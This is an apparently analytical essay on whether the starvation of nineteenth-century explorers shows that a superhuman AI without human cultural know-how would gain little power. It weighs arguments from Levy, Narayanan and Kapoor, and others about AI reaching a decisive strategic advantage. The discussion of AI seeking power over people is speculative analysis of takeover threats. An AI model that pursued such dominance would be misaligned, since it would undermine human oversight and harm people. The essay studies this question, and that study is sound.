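# Does the lost-explorer analogy apply to an AI inside documented human civilization?

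## The lost explorers and the argument drawn from them about AI

The lost-explorer analogy is an argument about how much power intelligence can bring on its own. During the nineteenth century, several parties of European and American explorers starved in places where local people had fed themselves for centuries. The explorers were as clever as the locals and often carried far more equipment, but they lacked know-how that the locals had learned from parents and neighbours, such as which plants are safe, how to catch the fish and what to wear in the cold. Some writers, including the philosopher Neil Levy, apply this lesson to a superhuman AI, meaning an AI that reasons, plans and learns better than any individual human. They argue that cleverness would not make up for an AI's missing know-how either. Whether they are right depends largely on how closely the situation of an AI working inside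 a modern society, with its libraries, laboratories and shops, resembles that of the explorers.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has done more than anyone to popularize cases of lost explorers. In a Maclean's interview, *Humans’ capacity for culture is the key to our success*, he said he has "a library of these things". The best known are Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition, Burke and Wills's crossing of Australia, and Isaac Strain's march through the Panamanian rainforest.

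### Franklin at King William Island

Franklin sailed in 1845 to look for the Northwest Passage, the sea route along the top of North America. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, call his expedition the best equipped in the history of British polar exploration. It had two ships, a picked crew, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island in 1846. Offord recounts in *DNA Analysis Throws New Light on the 1845 Franklin Arctic Expedition* that 105 men abandoned them in April 1848 and headed south for the mainland, with hundreds of miles to cross. Nobody survived. The Canadian research institute CIFAR counts 128 dead besides Franklin, so two dozen men had died before the march began.

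The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had by then lived around the island for most of a thousand years. Their name for its main harbour, Uqsuqtuuq, means "lots of fat". They made winter clothing from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur has the right thickness, and built snow houses with a low entrance tunnel that kept the warmth in. With no wood to burn, they burned seal fat in lamps carved from soapstone. Catching the seals took many skills. A hunter had to find a breathing hole under the snow, smell it to check that a seal still used it, and feel out the shape of the chamber below with a curved piece of antler. The hunter then covered the hole again, hung a bit of down over the gap, and stood still in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved.

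Boyd and colleagues attribute the deaths to the lack of this whole body of skill, not of any single trick. They also remark in *The cultural evolution of technology* that a manual of Inuit technology alone would run to hundreds of pages. Franklin's men had two years near the island and did not learn enough of these skills. It is difficult to judge how hard they tried, because very little of what they wrote in the ice has survived.

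### Burke and Wills at Cooper Creek

In December 1860 Robert O'Hara Burke set out with William Wills, John King and Charles Gray from a depot at Cooper Creek, in the dry interior of Australia, to reach the north coast. They took specially imported camels, a horse and food for twelve weeks (Henrich and McElreath 2003, *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution*). They reached the tidal swamps of the coast in eight weeks. On the way back the food ran short, they ate their pack animals, and Gray died. The other three got to the depot in April 1861 and found that the support crew had just left. They tried to walk to an outpost near Mount Hopeless, some 240 km away, but ran out of water and returned to the creek.

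The Yandruwandha, who lived there, were eating well. They stretched nets of plant fibre across the waterholes at night to catch fish. In dry seasons they relied on nardoo, a small fern that leaves hard spore cases on the mud when it dies. They pounded these into flour and baked it. The explorers could not work out how to catch the fish, and they tried and failed to trap birds and rats.

The explorers did copy part of the Yandruwandha's use of nardoo. The anthropologist Philip Clarke traces this through Wills's journal in a chapter included in the Milparinka Heritage and Tourism Association's *Published documents relating to the culture and language of Aboriginal people* (2023). In early May the Yandruwandha took Wills and Burke to their camp and fed them fish and nardoo bread until the two could eat no more. The men had seen only the finished product, and on 10 May Wills, on his own again,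 went out to look for a nardoo *tree*. A week later King noticed spore cases lying all over a mudflat, and Wills wrote that they could now support themselves until help came. They took a pounding stone from an empty shelter and began pounding the spore cases.

So they had the right plant and the right tool, and they were making flour that filled them. But by the middle of June Wills had severe constipation and wondered whether he should eat less of it, and by the end of the month he could not move. On 29 June he wrote that "starvation on nardoo is by no means very unpleasant" apart from the weakness, because his appetite was satisfied. He and Burke died within days.

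The usual explanation is an enzyme called thiaminase. It destroys thiamine (vitamin B1), which the body needs to use food, so a person can eat large meals and still starve. According to Animal Health Australia (2019), a lack of thiamine affects the heart and circulation and damages the nerves, causing numbness and weakness first in the legs and then in the arms. That fits Wills's decline fairly well, and King had lasting nerve damage. However, Animal Health Australia reports only that other writers have claimed nardoo played a large part in the disaster. If the explanation is right, the explorers had misleading feedback, meaning the signals that tell an agent whether an attempt has worked. Their quickest signal was a full stomach, which suggested that the food was nourishing them when it was not.

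Accounts differ on which preparation steps the explorers left out. According to the National Museum of Australia's *Burke and Wills*, the two men ate the plants raw, which is hard to reconcile with the journal's many mentions of pounding and with the nardoo bread that Henrich and McElreath describe. Clarke lists the proper steps as pounding, sluicing with water and baking, so the explorers may have skipped the sluicing. Yet he also quotes an 1894 observer, Bancroft, who watched people in south-west Queensland pound the cases, knead the flour with water and bake it in ashes, and who mentioned no sluicing. According to the BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?*, the Yandruwandha roasted the spores, ground them with water and exposed the cakes to ash, and each step removed some of the poison.

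Other writers put less weight on any single step. In *Burke and Wills and Nardoo*, the Friends of the Australian National Botanic Gardens say that the processing neutralised only part of the thiaminase, and that the Yandruwandha stayed healthy partly because they ate many other things. Edwin Welch, who helped lead the party that found King, did not know about the enzyme. He thought nardoo was a poor, indigestible food, and supposed in *The Tragedy of Cooper's Creek* that this mattered less to people who also ate other foods.

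Some months earlier, two other members of the same expedition, Lyons and McPherson, survived for weeks on a little nardoo flour a day. They had got lost near Torowoto, and their Aboriginal guide, Dick, had left them in the care of local people while he went for help. The rescuers found one man searching the ground for nardoo and the other baking cakes, and both lived. Perhaps their hosts had taught them the full procedure, or perhaps a few weeks on a small ration does limited harm to someone who has not just crossed a continent on foot. The evidence doesn't show which. So nobody has established the popular version, in which knowing one secret step in preparing nardoo would have saved Burke. If the narrow diet did most of the damage, the explorers needed fish, and to catch or obtain it they needed either nets or better relations with the people who owned them.

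### Strain in the Darien

In 1854, Lieutenant Strain led a party of 27 Americans into the Isthmus of Darien to scout a canal route. *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (Henrich, 2023) describes them as experienced frontiersmen with guns and ample supplies, who ignored the advice of the Cuna, the people of that forest. They soon ran out of food. When their fishhook broke, they could not catch fish, and they failed to make the hooks, spears, weirs and canoes that the Cuna routinely made. They repeatedly poisoned themselves on plants and animals, including a toad. When the party split up, its members tried to signal to one another with gunshots, but nobody heard them. The Cuna used drums, because low sounds carry further through dense forest.

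Six of the 27 men died. Most of the others survived on palm nuts, whose acid ate away their teeth, until a British survey team arrived with Cuna canoes and Cuna guides. The know-how these men lacked is easier to list than in Franklin's case, and the outcome was milder.

### Two who lived

The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on King William Island from 1903, with a crew far smaller than Franklin's. He went looking for the Netsilik, who taught him to make clothes from skins, hunt seals and handle dog sleds. His crew survived and completed the first voyage through the Northwest Passage, and he later used the same skills in his race to the South Pole.

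After Burke and Wills died, King lived for a fortnight on a store of nardoo he found in an empty shelter, then joined a band of Yandruwandha. The women gave him nardoo each day, and the men sometimes gave him fish. He shot birds for them in return, and he won the lasting friendship of one couple by treating the woman's infected arm with boiled water and silver nitrate. He was still with the band when the relief party reached him in September 1861. As far as Clarke's account shows, King never mastered the preparation of nardoo himself, but got prepared nardoo by being useful to people who had.

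Amundsen acquired the know-how himself, while King got help from people who had it. An AI that lacked some skill might try either approach.

### Cumulative culture and tacit knowledge

Boyd and colleagues used the lost explorers to argue that humans could spread across the globe mostly because they learn from one another. Their opponents in this dispute about human evolution, including the psychologists John Tooby, Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker, credited people's ability to improvise, reasoning out new tools and tactics wherever they are. Boyd and colleagues argued that if improvisation were the main reason, stranded crews of able adults should have managed, but they did not.

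This is called *cumulative culture*, meaning knowledge and practices that build up over generations because people copy and improve what others do. Henrich describes a loop in which each generation learns know-how from the one before, filters and recombines it, adds a little, and passes on a larger and better-adapted set to the next. After enough generations, there is more know-how than any individual could work out in a lifetime, and the people who use it may not know why it works.

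The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are arguably better evidence for this than the explorers, because they were neither new to the country nor under a bad commander. An epidemic in the 1820s killed many of their older and more knowledgeable people. The survivors remembered that kayaks, bows and fishing spears had existed, but for about forty years they could not make them, and their numbers fell. Migrants from Baffin Island brought the tools back around 1862, and the Polar Inuit took them up at once. There is also some experimental support in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, in which Derex and Boyd (2015) had people build virtual artefacts on a computer. Groups made more complex artefacts than any isolated individual managed in the same time. Individual reasoning also mattered a good deal for producing innovations, so culture alone does not explain them.

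*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people use but have not put into words, or cannot. The usual example is riding a bicycle. Bancroft described another from Queensland, where women held a handful of nardoo cases in the left hand and let a few drop at a time onto the stone by moving the little finger aside, while the right hand struck. His description fits in a sentence, but a reader would still need a lot of practice to do it.

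Tacit knowledge is different from knowing what to do without knowing why. Henrich describes cooks in the Americas who add wood ash to their maize. The ash releases niacin, a vitamin that prevents the disease pellagra, but when asked, the cooks called it their custom and thought it unnecessary. Their recipe is not tacit, since anyone can write down "add ash", but they don't know the reason for it. A stranger with the written recipe would be safe if he followed it exactly, but would risk pellagra if he left out steps he thought unnecessary.

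### The argument about AI, premise by premise

The conclusion about AI usually concerns large-scale power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for this is a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead over everyone else large enough to let its holder dominate the world. An AI could be very useful, very rich or very dangerous without having one. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The explorers were intelligent, motivated and well equipped, and they had weeks, months or even years in which to learn.
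2. They starved anyway, in places where local foragers lived well.
3. The locals were no more intelligent than the explorers. They differed in inherited know-how, so the lack of that know-how explains the deaths.
4. Know-how of this kind builds up over generations, and no single mind, however intelligent, could work it out alone in the time available.
5. A superhuman AI that sought power in the human world would be in the explorers' position: it would lack the know-how that its aims require, and would have no adequate way to get it. *(This premise assumes the resemblance between the AI and the explorers.)*
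6. So a superhuman AI would gain little power from its intelligence, and would not reach a decisive strategic advantage.

The historical part is open to challenge, because missing know-how is not the only possible explanation for the deaths. Boyd and colleagues themselves say that scurvy helped kill Franklin's men, and two dozen were dead before anyone had to march. Lead from the tinned food was once a popular explanation, but National Geographic's *DNA reveals 4 lost men from the doomed Franklin polar expedition* gives it no major role. Party size may matter more. The Central Inuit, including the Netsilik, lived in small groups in country that was poor even by Arctic standards, and 105 sailors arriving together might have gone hungry even with every Netsilik skill. For Burke, the obvious alternative explanation is bad leadership. A reviewer in the Australian Book Review ranks him well below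 his contemporaries Stuart and Gregory, and Clarke faults him for turning the expedition into a race, abandoning the plan to wait for a kinder season, and going on without Aboriginal guides. All this weakens the claim that ignorance alone killed the explorers, especially in Franklin's case. But it gives little support to the view that intelligence is enough, because scurvy was partly due to not knowing what to eat, and some of Burke's worst decisions cut him off from people who did know. He once refused a gift of fish and had King fire a revolver. Strain also turned down advice that the Cuna had offered. Both men had a source of know-how within reach and rejected it, which is a different failure from having none.

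The words "however intelligent" in the fourth premise also go beyond the evidence. Franklin's officers and the Netsilik belonged to one species with the same range of ability, so the comparison shows that ordinary human intelligence does not replace a missing culture, but not what a much greater intelligence would do. The explorers are a reasonable guide to an AI slightly better than the best human, but a weak one to an AI that could run through thousands of fish trap designs in an afternoon. An AI that ran as many copies, all sharing what they found, might have more in common with the groups in Derex and Boyd's experiment than with a lone castaway.

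The remaining assumption is that an AI's situation would resemble the explorers'. None of the three disasters can support it, because they are evidence only about the explorers. The survivors' experiences suggest how much the argument depends on this assumption. Amundsen faced the same island as Franklin but survived because people were willing to teach him, while King needed only people who would feed him. To support the assumption, a defender of the analogy has to show that an AI would be more like Burke in June 1861 than like Amundsen, because much of what it needed was unwritten, held by people who would not share it, or not yet known to anyone.

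## The view that the analogy holds: intelligence without culture gains little power

Neil Levy, a philosopher at Macquarie University and Oxford, makes the most direct case that the explorers' lesson applies to machines. In *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, Levy (2016) uses the fates of Franklin and Burke to assess the *singularity*, a runaway growth in machine intelligence in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. He thinks it reasonable to expect machines far more intelligent than people this century, but doubts that they would then control our fate as we now control that of gorillas.

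### The Martian model

Levy argues against what he calls the *Martian model*, the view that people spread across the Earth mainly by improvising. He names it after the novel and film *The Martian*, whose hero is stranded on Mars and survives by scientific ingenuity. Boyd and colleagues also opposed this view. Levy attributes it to Pinker, but he thinks most people hold it because it is intuitive, without having read any evolutionary psychology.

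Levy's case against it begins with the nardoo story in its simple form, in which Burke's men missed one step, the roasting. That detail is less certain than he suggests, but he has other evidence. In one experiment, Nagell, Olguin and Tomasello showed children and chimpanzees a poor way to pull in sweets, using a rake held tines down so that sweets slipped through the gaps. The chimpanzees turned the rake over and used the flat side, while the children tended to copy the demonstration. Levy takes this as a sign that copying local ways has usually served people better than working things out for themselves. He adds that human intelligence has probably changed far less since the species appeared, roughly 200,000 years ago, than human mastery of the world has in the last 50,000. He thinks even science, which the film celebrates, succeeds mainly because scientists divide up the work.

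This is a fairly persuasive account of human history. But Levy also claims that human problem-solving is "not very much more impressive" than that of gorillas or baboons, and the explorers' example doesn't support that. Amundsen learned to live on King William Island in two winters, which a baboon would not have managed even with Netsilik teachers. Absorbing a culture takes a lot of intelligence, even if intelligence alone does not produce one. The rake experiment can also be read against this view, because the chimpanzees lost fewer sweets. Copying helps when the person being copied knows better, and an AI could presumably copy or reason depending on which worked.

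### From human history to the power of machines

Levy argues that people expect a more intelligent machine to be more powerful largely because they think intelligence made humans powerful. If they are wrong about humans, they should be less confident about the machine. He allows that machines might still come to dominate through intelligence even though people did not, just as people can outcompete birds without learning to fly.

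This removes one reason to expect a superhuman AI to be powerful, without giving any reason to expect it to be weak. There could easily be other reasons to expect it to be powerful, and Levy discusses one at length. Perhaps people need culture only because individual minds are so limited. A scientist tends to look for evidence that favours her own theory and overlook the rest. A scientific community corrects for this because her rivals are just as keen to find evidence against her theory. An AI without this bias, running on faster processors, might not need rivals.

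Levy answers first that some mental shortcuts are unavoidable at any speed, because there is no limit to what might be relevant. Someone choosing a restaurant could consider price, distance, weather, the phase of the moon and so on indefinitely, so any reasoner needs a rule for when to stop. He also answers that some faults of individuals may be useful in a group. A group of stubborn advocates may explore the options more thoroughly than a group of dispassionate judges, in which case designers who removed the stubbornness would make the group worse.

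These are fair points, and they suggest that an AI would need rules of thumb and might benefit from arguing with others. But they don't show that its rules of thumb would be no better than ours, or that it would have to argue with people instead of other AIs.

### Why reading the books might not be enough

An obvious objection is that an AI could simply read what people have learned. Levy takes this seriously. He imagines AIs gleaning the techniques of human culture from journals, newspapers and novels, all "conveniently digitized for easy access", and he grants that in an unchanging world this would settle the matter. The AIs would have the same culture as people and more intelligence, so they would have greater intellectual powers. (He adds in a note that this assumes know-how can be put into words, which he doubts.)

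He replies that the world is changing faster than ever, and that the arrival of AIs would probably speed it up further. An AI that had the contents of human culture at one moment would soon find that know-how out of date. It might try to stop the world from changing, but to do that it would already need the power it hoped to gain.

This reply works against an AI that reads everything once and then stops. A medical AI that stopped reading in December 2019 would have known a good deal about coronaviruses and nothing about treating COVID-19. But no human doctor knew how to treat it either, and an AI that kept reading would have had each new finding as soon as doctors published it. The AI is at a disadvantage because people take time to write down what they learn and never write some of it down. The delay matters more in a changing world, but how much more depends on the field. It could be a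 few days for a published genetic sequence and many years for the working habits of a good factory.

Levy accepts that copying is advantageous only when conditions change at a moderate pace, and that innovation beats imitation when they change very fast. Very fast change would therefore seem to favour the more inventive party, which might well be the AI. Levy answers that the internet lets people spread innovations quickly enough for copying to keep up. He may be right, but an AI can use the internet too.

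He comes close to conceding the point in his final note. He agrees that AIs could seemingly be more intelligent than people and also keep up with every human innovation, and that such AIs would have greater intellectual mastery than people. But he argues that they would still need people, as "flourishing cultural beings", to keep producing the innovations. So the changing world does not by itself keep an AI weak. In this version, the AI's dependence on people for new knowledge protects them, but only until it can produce enough of its own.

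### AIs with a culture of their own

Levy sees no obstacle in principle to AIs developing their own cumulative culture, and he thinks they might be better at it than people are. They could adjust the habits that lead a group to take up some innovations and ignore others, or try out cultural variants in simulation and keep the ones that work. He calls the result a *cultural ratchet*, in which each improvement makes the next easier.

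Levy has now described a way for machines to become very powerful, so he bases his optimism on the value of diversity instead. Groups whose members think alike tend to drift towards extreme views and overlook possibilities, while groups with real differences of opinion search more widely. AIs would therefore have a reason to keep people around, in conditions good enough for them to keep investigating questions that interested the AIs. The AIs might simulate this diversity, but Levy thinks it may be more efficient to use what already exists. He also expects people to benefit from whatever the AIs invent, because innovations have often spread even between hostile groups.

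I find no way to make this carry much weight.

Levy's argument gives AIs a reason to keep some people thinking, but not to leave people in charge or to keep eight billion of them. Levy says that human contributions would be worth more if people did not fall too far behind, but we should expect them to fall behind if the ratchet turns quickly. AIs of different designs might also disagree with one another enough to do without human dissent. His own example of innovations passing between rivals is not very comforting, because in it one group adopts the other's ways and is absorbed by it.

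More basically, this part of the paper doesn't support the lost-explorer analogy because the value of diversity bears only on what an AI would want, and the explorers were meant to show limits on what it could do. A reader who needs reassurance about what an AI would want has already accepted that it could have the power.

Levy writes that nothing in the paper amounts to "anything like a decisive argument", and he lists ways he could be wrong. A superintelligence might not need culture at all. The AIs' cultural progress might do people more harm than good, or the AIs might simulate diversity well enough not to need real diversity. He claims only that people should hesitate before assuming that superintelligence brings mastery, which is much weaker than claiming that a superhuman AI *would* gain little power.

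### Having the products of culture and taking part in it

In the more recent *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) draws a distinction that Levy could have used. Current AI systems learn from the products of centuries of accumulated knowledge, but in Bakshi's view they do not take part in the process that accumulates it. *Cultural transmission* is one of 23 constraints he proposes on general intelligence, by which he means the capacity to acquire and use skills in any domain, given enough time and information. He argues that none of the constraints reduces to another, so progress on one does not bring progress on the rest.

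Bakshi, a lawyer, takes his best example from the common law. An AI system may have learned from a vast number of judgments, but it has never settled a dispute or written an opinion that later judges cited, distinguished and reinterpreted. He holds that as of early 2026 no deployed system took part in this sense. His distinction between learning from judgments and taking part improves on Levy's snapshot argument because it applies even to an AI that reads every judgment on the day it appears. A judge also learns which arguments nearly persuaded her colleagues and which they dropped before anyone wrote the opinion.

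Bakshi admits that it is harder to establish that an AI needs to take part in cultural transmission than that it needs its products. He falls back on a more moderate claim, that the intelligence of human civilization is spread across the process of transmission rather than contained in individual minds. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much an outsider could do with the products alone. General intelligence is also not the same as power, so an AI could fall short of Bakshi's standard and still become very rich or very dangerous.

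It is also becoming harder to say that AI systems stand outside the process. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, noted in 2025 that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said AI wrote 30% of the company's code. Other programmers then read, correct and build on that code. Contributing code in this way is more than reading, though it may not be participation in Bakshi's full sense, which involves engaging with the reasons behind earlier work and extending them.

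Bakshi predicts that, across different families of AI models, scores for cultural transmission will track scores for institutional intelligence more closely than either tracks causal reasoning. The prediction fails if, over at least ten comparisons, causal reasoning correlates with transmission just as strongly as institutional intelligence does. But he suggests measuring transmission by how well a model picks up tasks in new domains from a few examples, which a clever castaway could do alone. Either result could therefore be weak evidence about whether an AI has to join a culture to become powerful.

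### Experience as a speed limit

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw on the history of technology to argue that the debate about AI should be about power rather than intelligence. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but are more powerful because of their knowledge and tools. Levy makes a similar point about culture. Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI is itself one of these tools, so it also makes the people who use it more capable, and the relevant comparison is between an AI and people working with AI.

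They also argue that an AI could not get all the know-how it needs by reading. Their main comparison is between chess and driving. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology let them drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which improved the technology. But that loop took more than two decades, because crashes can cause serious harm and developers had to expand the driving cautiously in each round.

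Narayanan and Kapoor expect something similar in ordinary workplaces. Much of the knowledge in an organization is tacit, so an AI could not pick it up passively. It would have to learn on the job in each sector, and for complex tasks perhaps in each organization. Narayanan wrote in slides for a World Bank talk: "Learning from the internet is over. Now AI needs to learn by doing." Privacy rules and commercial caution would stop the AI from pooling everything it learned.

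One of their cases shows how records can mislead a system that lacks the experience behind them. The company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it seemed highly accurate in internal tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. The tool took into account whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. The early results were encouraging for the wrong reason, like the explorers' full stomachs. But the tool was a fairly simple predictor, and the AI Futures Project regards such examples as relics of the 2010s. A superhuman AI might well notice that the antibiotics came after the diagnosis.

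Electrification is a better case for Narayanan and Kapoor, because the know-how did not exist yet and so could not be looked up. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. Factory owners gained much from it only after they redesigned their buildings around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and organized workers. They learned how to do this through experiments across many industries. This history does not show how many of those experiments a much better planner could have skipped.

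Narayanan and Kapoor think that an AI would often need to experiment on people or organizations to learn things nobody knows yet, for example by running drug trials or testing economic policies. They see this as a hard limit, because such experiments burden society, and societies probably will not let AI developers scale them up rapidly.

### The reply about data efficiency

The AI Futures Project responds to the driving example by pointing out that a teenager can learn to drive within months while practising only now and then, and the quickest can get by after ten to twenty hours. If there is a fundamental limit on how fast anything can learn to drive, it must allow learning at least that fast. The group suggests that AI took longer because it was less *data-efficient*, meaning that it needed more experience to learn the same thing. On this view, the argument for decades-long loops assumes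 that future AIs will never be much more data-efficient than current ones, or at least never more so than people, and the group sees no justification for that assumption.

It treats knowledge of society as a skill like any other. Some people advance social science by reading history, talking to others and occasionally running experiments, and a more data-efficient AI might do this better. The group notes that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, and asks how efficient it would have to become before it could learn something useful from them.

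The teenager shows that learning to drive need not take decades, but she is weak evidence against the importance of experience and culture. Before her first lesson, she has spent about sixteen years moving around the physical world, much of it as a passenger, and then someone who can drive teaches her. Her ten hours at the wheel are only the last small part of her training. Developers can copy a trained AI, though, so it would need to go through the long part only once, while every teenager has to start from birth.

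Data efficiency reduces the number of trials an AI needs, but not the time each trial takes. Doctors who want to know whether a drug keeps patients alive for five years have to wait five years, unless they find an earlier sign that reliably predicts survival. Data efficiency also doesn't help with knowledge that never reaches the AI. Even hundreds of millions of conversations contain only what people choose to type, so a company's unwritten routines may hardly appear in them.

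Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, saying that the reply mostly failed to address their argument. They argued that many limits on an AI's power are external to it, so it could not overcome them by improving its own technical design. One of their examples is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the harm of not modernizing it. Better learning would not obviously fix that, because the obstacle is that institutions are hard to reform. The AI Futures Project, however, expects a superintelligence to help with such obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

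The two sides disagree most about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AIs do the research that produces better AIs. The AI Futures Project considers this the key point because it expects the loop to produce systems so capable that today's estimates of what AI cannot do become irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor gave it little space because they thought the external obstacles would remain regardless. They acknowledged in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that achieving recursive self-improvement would make this more likely.

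Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, an AI would have more time to learn than the explorers did. Burke had a few weeks to learn how to feed himself at Cooper Creek before he starved. An AI that learns slowly, workplace by workplace, may have learned most of what it lacked after some decades. Slow learning would matter most to an AI trying to get far ahead of everyone else, because people and rival AIs would be learning during those decades too.

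## The view that the analogy fails: an AI starts with the records the explorers lacked

Burke starved at Cooper Creek while the Yandruwandha, who lived there, ate fish and made daily use of the know-how he needed. For those who reject the lost-explorer analogy, the main lesson of his death is that the explorers could use local know-how but had no access to it. Amundsen and King lived once they found people to teach or feed them. An AI trained on human text starts with much of what cumulative culture has stored, so it would not lack what Burke lacked.

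People who hold this view can accept almost everything Henrich says about human history. If human power comes from culture and owes little to individual intelligence, then an AI that has absorbed the culture has the main source of that power, plus whatever its own intelligence adds. They need to reject only the fifth premise, that an AI would be in the explorers' position.

Some of Henrich's own examples fit this view. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, that camels that escaped from an expedition in Australia survived in the interior, where the explorers could not. Camels can smell water a mile away, and their digestion breaks down poisons in food. People have lost much of that ability because cooking and other practices serve the same purpose. On this view, training on text would be another way to acquire what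 an AI needs, just as camels inherit what they need through their genes and Yandruwandha children learned it through years of teaching.

A crop can spread without the knowledge of how to prepare it. Bitter cassava, a South American root crop, contains cyanide. Rinsing the root improves its taste but leaves enough poison to cause harm over the years, so people in South America developed a long procedure that makes it safe. When the plant reached Africa, people there ate it badly prepared and developed goitre. The procedure has since been published, and an AI that had read it would know how to make cassava safe before it ever had to deal with the plant.

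### An explorer and an AI compared

The table compares an explorer in Franklin's or Burke's position with an AI inside a documented civilization. A documented civilization is a society that has recorded most of its knowledge in text, data, code and images, and whose tools and services are for sale.

| | Explorer | AI in a documented civilization |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Books from home; the local know-how was unwritten | Text, data, code and images on most subjects, including many local techniques |
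| Instruments | Compasses, guns and magnetic equipment, but nothing that could reveal a vitamin deficiency | Laboratory equipment, sensors and simulations, where someone gives it access |
| Markets | No shops; some exchange with local people | Most tools, materials and services, if it has money and a way to pay |
| Helpers | Local people, whose help some parties turned down | Users, colleagues, paid contractors and other AIs |
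| Speed of reading | A few hundred words a minute | Many human lifetimes of text during training |
| Copying what one has learned | Each man had to learn for himself, and his skill died with him | Every copy of a trained system starts with all that the system learned |

The AI is better off in every row of the table, but some of its advantages are less secure than others. Its reading and copying abilities are part of the technology, while its access to instruments, markets and helpers depends on other people, who may refuse it. An AI on an isolated computer would still have what it learned from records in training, but perhaps nothing else in the table.

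### The books on Franklin's ships

Franklin's men also had plenty of books, so the comparison of records needs a closer look. According to the Mystic Seaport maritime museum's *Sir John Franklin's Last Arctic Expedition*, the Terror carried 1,200 volumes and the Erebus probably at least as many. Another extract collected by the museum gives the Erebus 1,700. In June 1845 Commander James Fitzjames wrote that he and his companions had catalogued their books and found "a most splendid collection" (quoted in *The Library of the Erebus and Terror*, 2009). The catalogue is lost (*Library of the Erebus and Terror II*, 2011), and estimates of the total vary.

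The ships were just as well supplied with instruments. They had everything needed for research in geology, botany and zoology, and elaborate equipment for measuring the Earth's magnetism, which Colonel Sabine had taught several officers to use. So the contrast between explorers who lacked records and an AI that would have them is too simple.

A better version of the claim is that records help only if they fit the task. Franklin's library suited the voyage its planners expected. It included treatises on steam engines and, according to Mystic Seaport's *Ice Blink*, works on navigation, astronomy, medicine and religion. But once ice had trapped the ships, the task was to feed more than a hundred men from the sea ice. The most promising books for that were the narratives of earlier Arctic expeditions by Ross and Parry, which may well have described Inuit clothing and hunting. But a traveller's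 account of a seal hunt is much less detailed than the manual of several hundred pages that Boyd and colleagues thought Inuit technology would require. The men also could not carry a library on foot. In 1859 searchers found five Bibles and a copy of *The Vicar of Wakefield* among the party's remains.

Suppose Burke could have consulted an AI that had read everything now in print about Cooper Creek. It could have warned him about the thiaminase in nardoo and told him to eat fish and stay on good terms with the people who caught them. Published accounts disagree about which preparation steps make nardoo safe, so the AI could not have been certain of a recipe, and the sensible advice would have been to follow all the steps. This advice might well have saved him, though someone would still have had to make the nets or ask for the fish.

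However, much of this literature exists because Burke and Wills died and later chemists and botanists worked out what might have gone wrong. An AI limited to what was in print in June 1861 would have read nothing about thiaminase. An AI's advantage over the explorers is much smaller for problems that people haven't already met and written about.

### Limits that made people need culture

The psychologist and computer scientist Tom Griffiths offers a reason to think that an AI could also go beyond the records more easily than a person could. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), he traces much of human intelligence to three limits: people have short lives in which to learn, a single brain with fixed computing power, and no way to transfer the contents of one brain directly to another. Culture partly makes up for all three. Division of labour lets a specialist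 learn from more examples of one thing, writing preserves what she learned after her death, and teaching gives a learner with little time better material than he would find alone.

Machines need not share these limits. A person learns from less than a million hours of experience. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, learned from more than 400 billion *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that such a model processes. Griffiths calculates that someone speaking 150 words a minute without a break would need over 5,000 years to produce that much. Nearly everything Franklin's men had learned about the ice was lost when they died, but developers can copy what one AI system learns to another. Griffiths remarks that even being destroyed might not be a bad outcome for a system that could pass on its data to another copy.

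GPT-3 also shows that reading alone has limits. It had processed far more text than any human, yet nobody would have called it superhuman in general. It was roughly the reverse of Franklin's officers, with vast records but limited ability to reason about them. The case against the analogy therefore needs an AI with both the records and the intelligence. A superhuman AI has the intelligence by definition, but we can't tell from the amount of text used in training when developers will have built one.

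Griffiths goes on to describe cultural evolution as an algorithm that spreads a calculation across many limited brains. Suppose that each person in a community holds one hypothesis, *h*, about how to make a plant safe to eat. The community makes a series of observations, *d*₁ to *d*ₙ, of what happens to people who eat it. If these observations are independent of one another once *h* is given, Bayes' rule says how belief in *h* should change:

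p(*h* | *d*₁, …, *d*ₙ) ∝ p(*d*ₙ | *h*) × p(*h* | *d*₁, …, *d*ₙ₋₁)

The new probability of the hypothesis is proportional to its old probability multiplied by how well it predicted the latest observation. Nobody in the community has to calculate this. If each new generation tends to copy the people whose hypotheses predicted well, the share of people who hold each hypothesis comes to approximate its probability. Computer scientists call the equivalent method a *particle filter*.

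A large enough machine could hold the whole population of hypotheses itself and update them all at once, without several generations of villagers. But it would still need the observations. An AI weighing a million theories about nardoo can't learn which is right until it finds out what happened to the people who ate it. Culture seems to provide both a way around the limits of small brains, which an AI might do without, and a stock of results from things people tried, which an AI has to read or collect again.

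An AI may also not need to learn every skill in its human form. The fastest human solvers of the Rubik's cube use around fifty moves, following routines that fit in a short booklet. Researchers have used computers to show that twenty moves are always enough, but the shortest solutions form a table too large for anyone to memorize. Much human know-how is probably also shaped by what people can remember and carry out, so an AI that failed to learn a human routine might have a better one.

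Griffiths accepts that machines still face these limits in some settings. Data is scarce in particle physics and cosmology no matter how fast a machine can read, and a system adapting to a new user must learn from a few examples, much as a person would. The AI that most resembles Franklin is a space probe, which Griffiths suggests would face most of the human limits together, with little power and a slow link to Earth.

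### What it costs to learn alone

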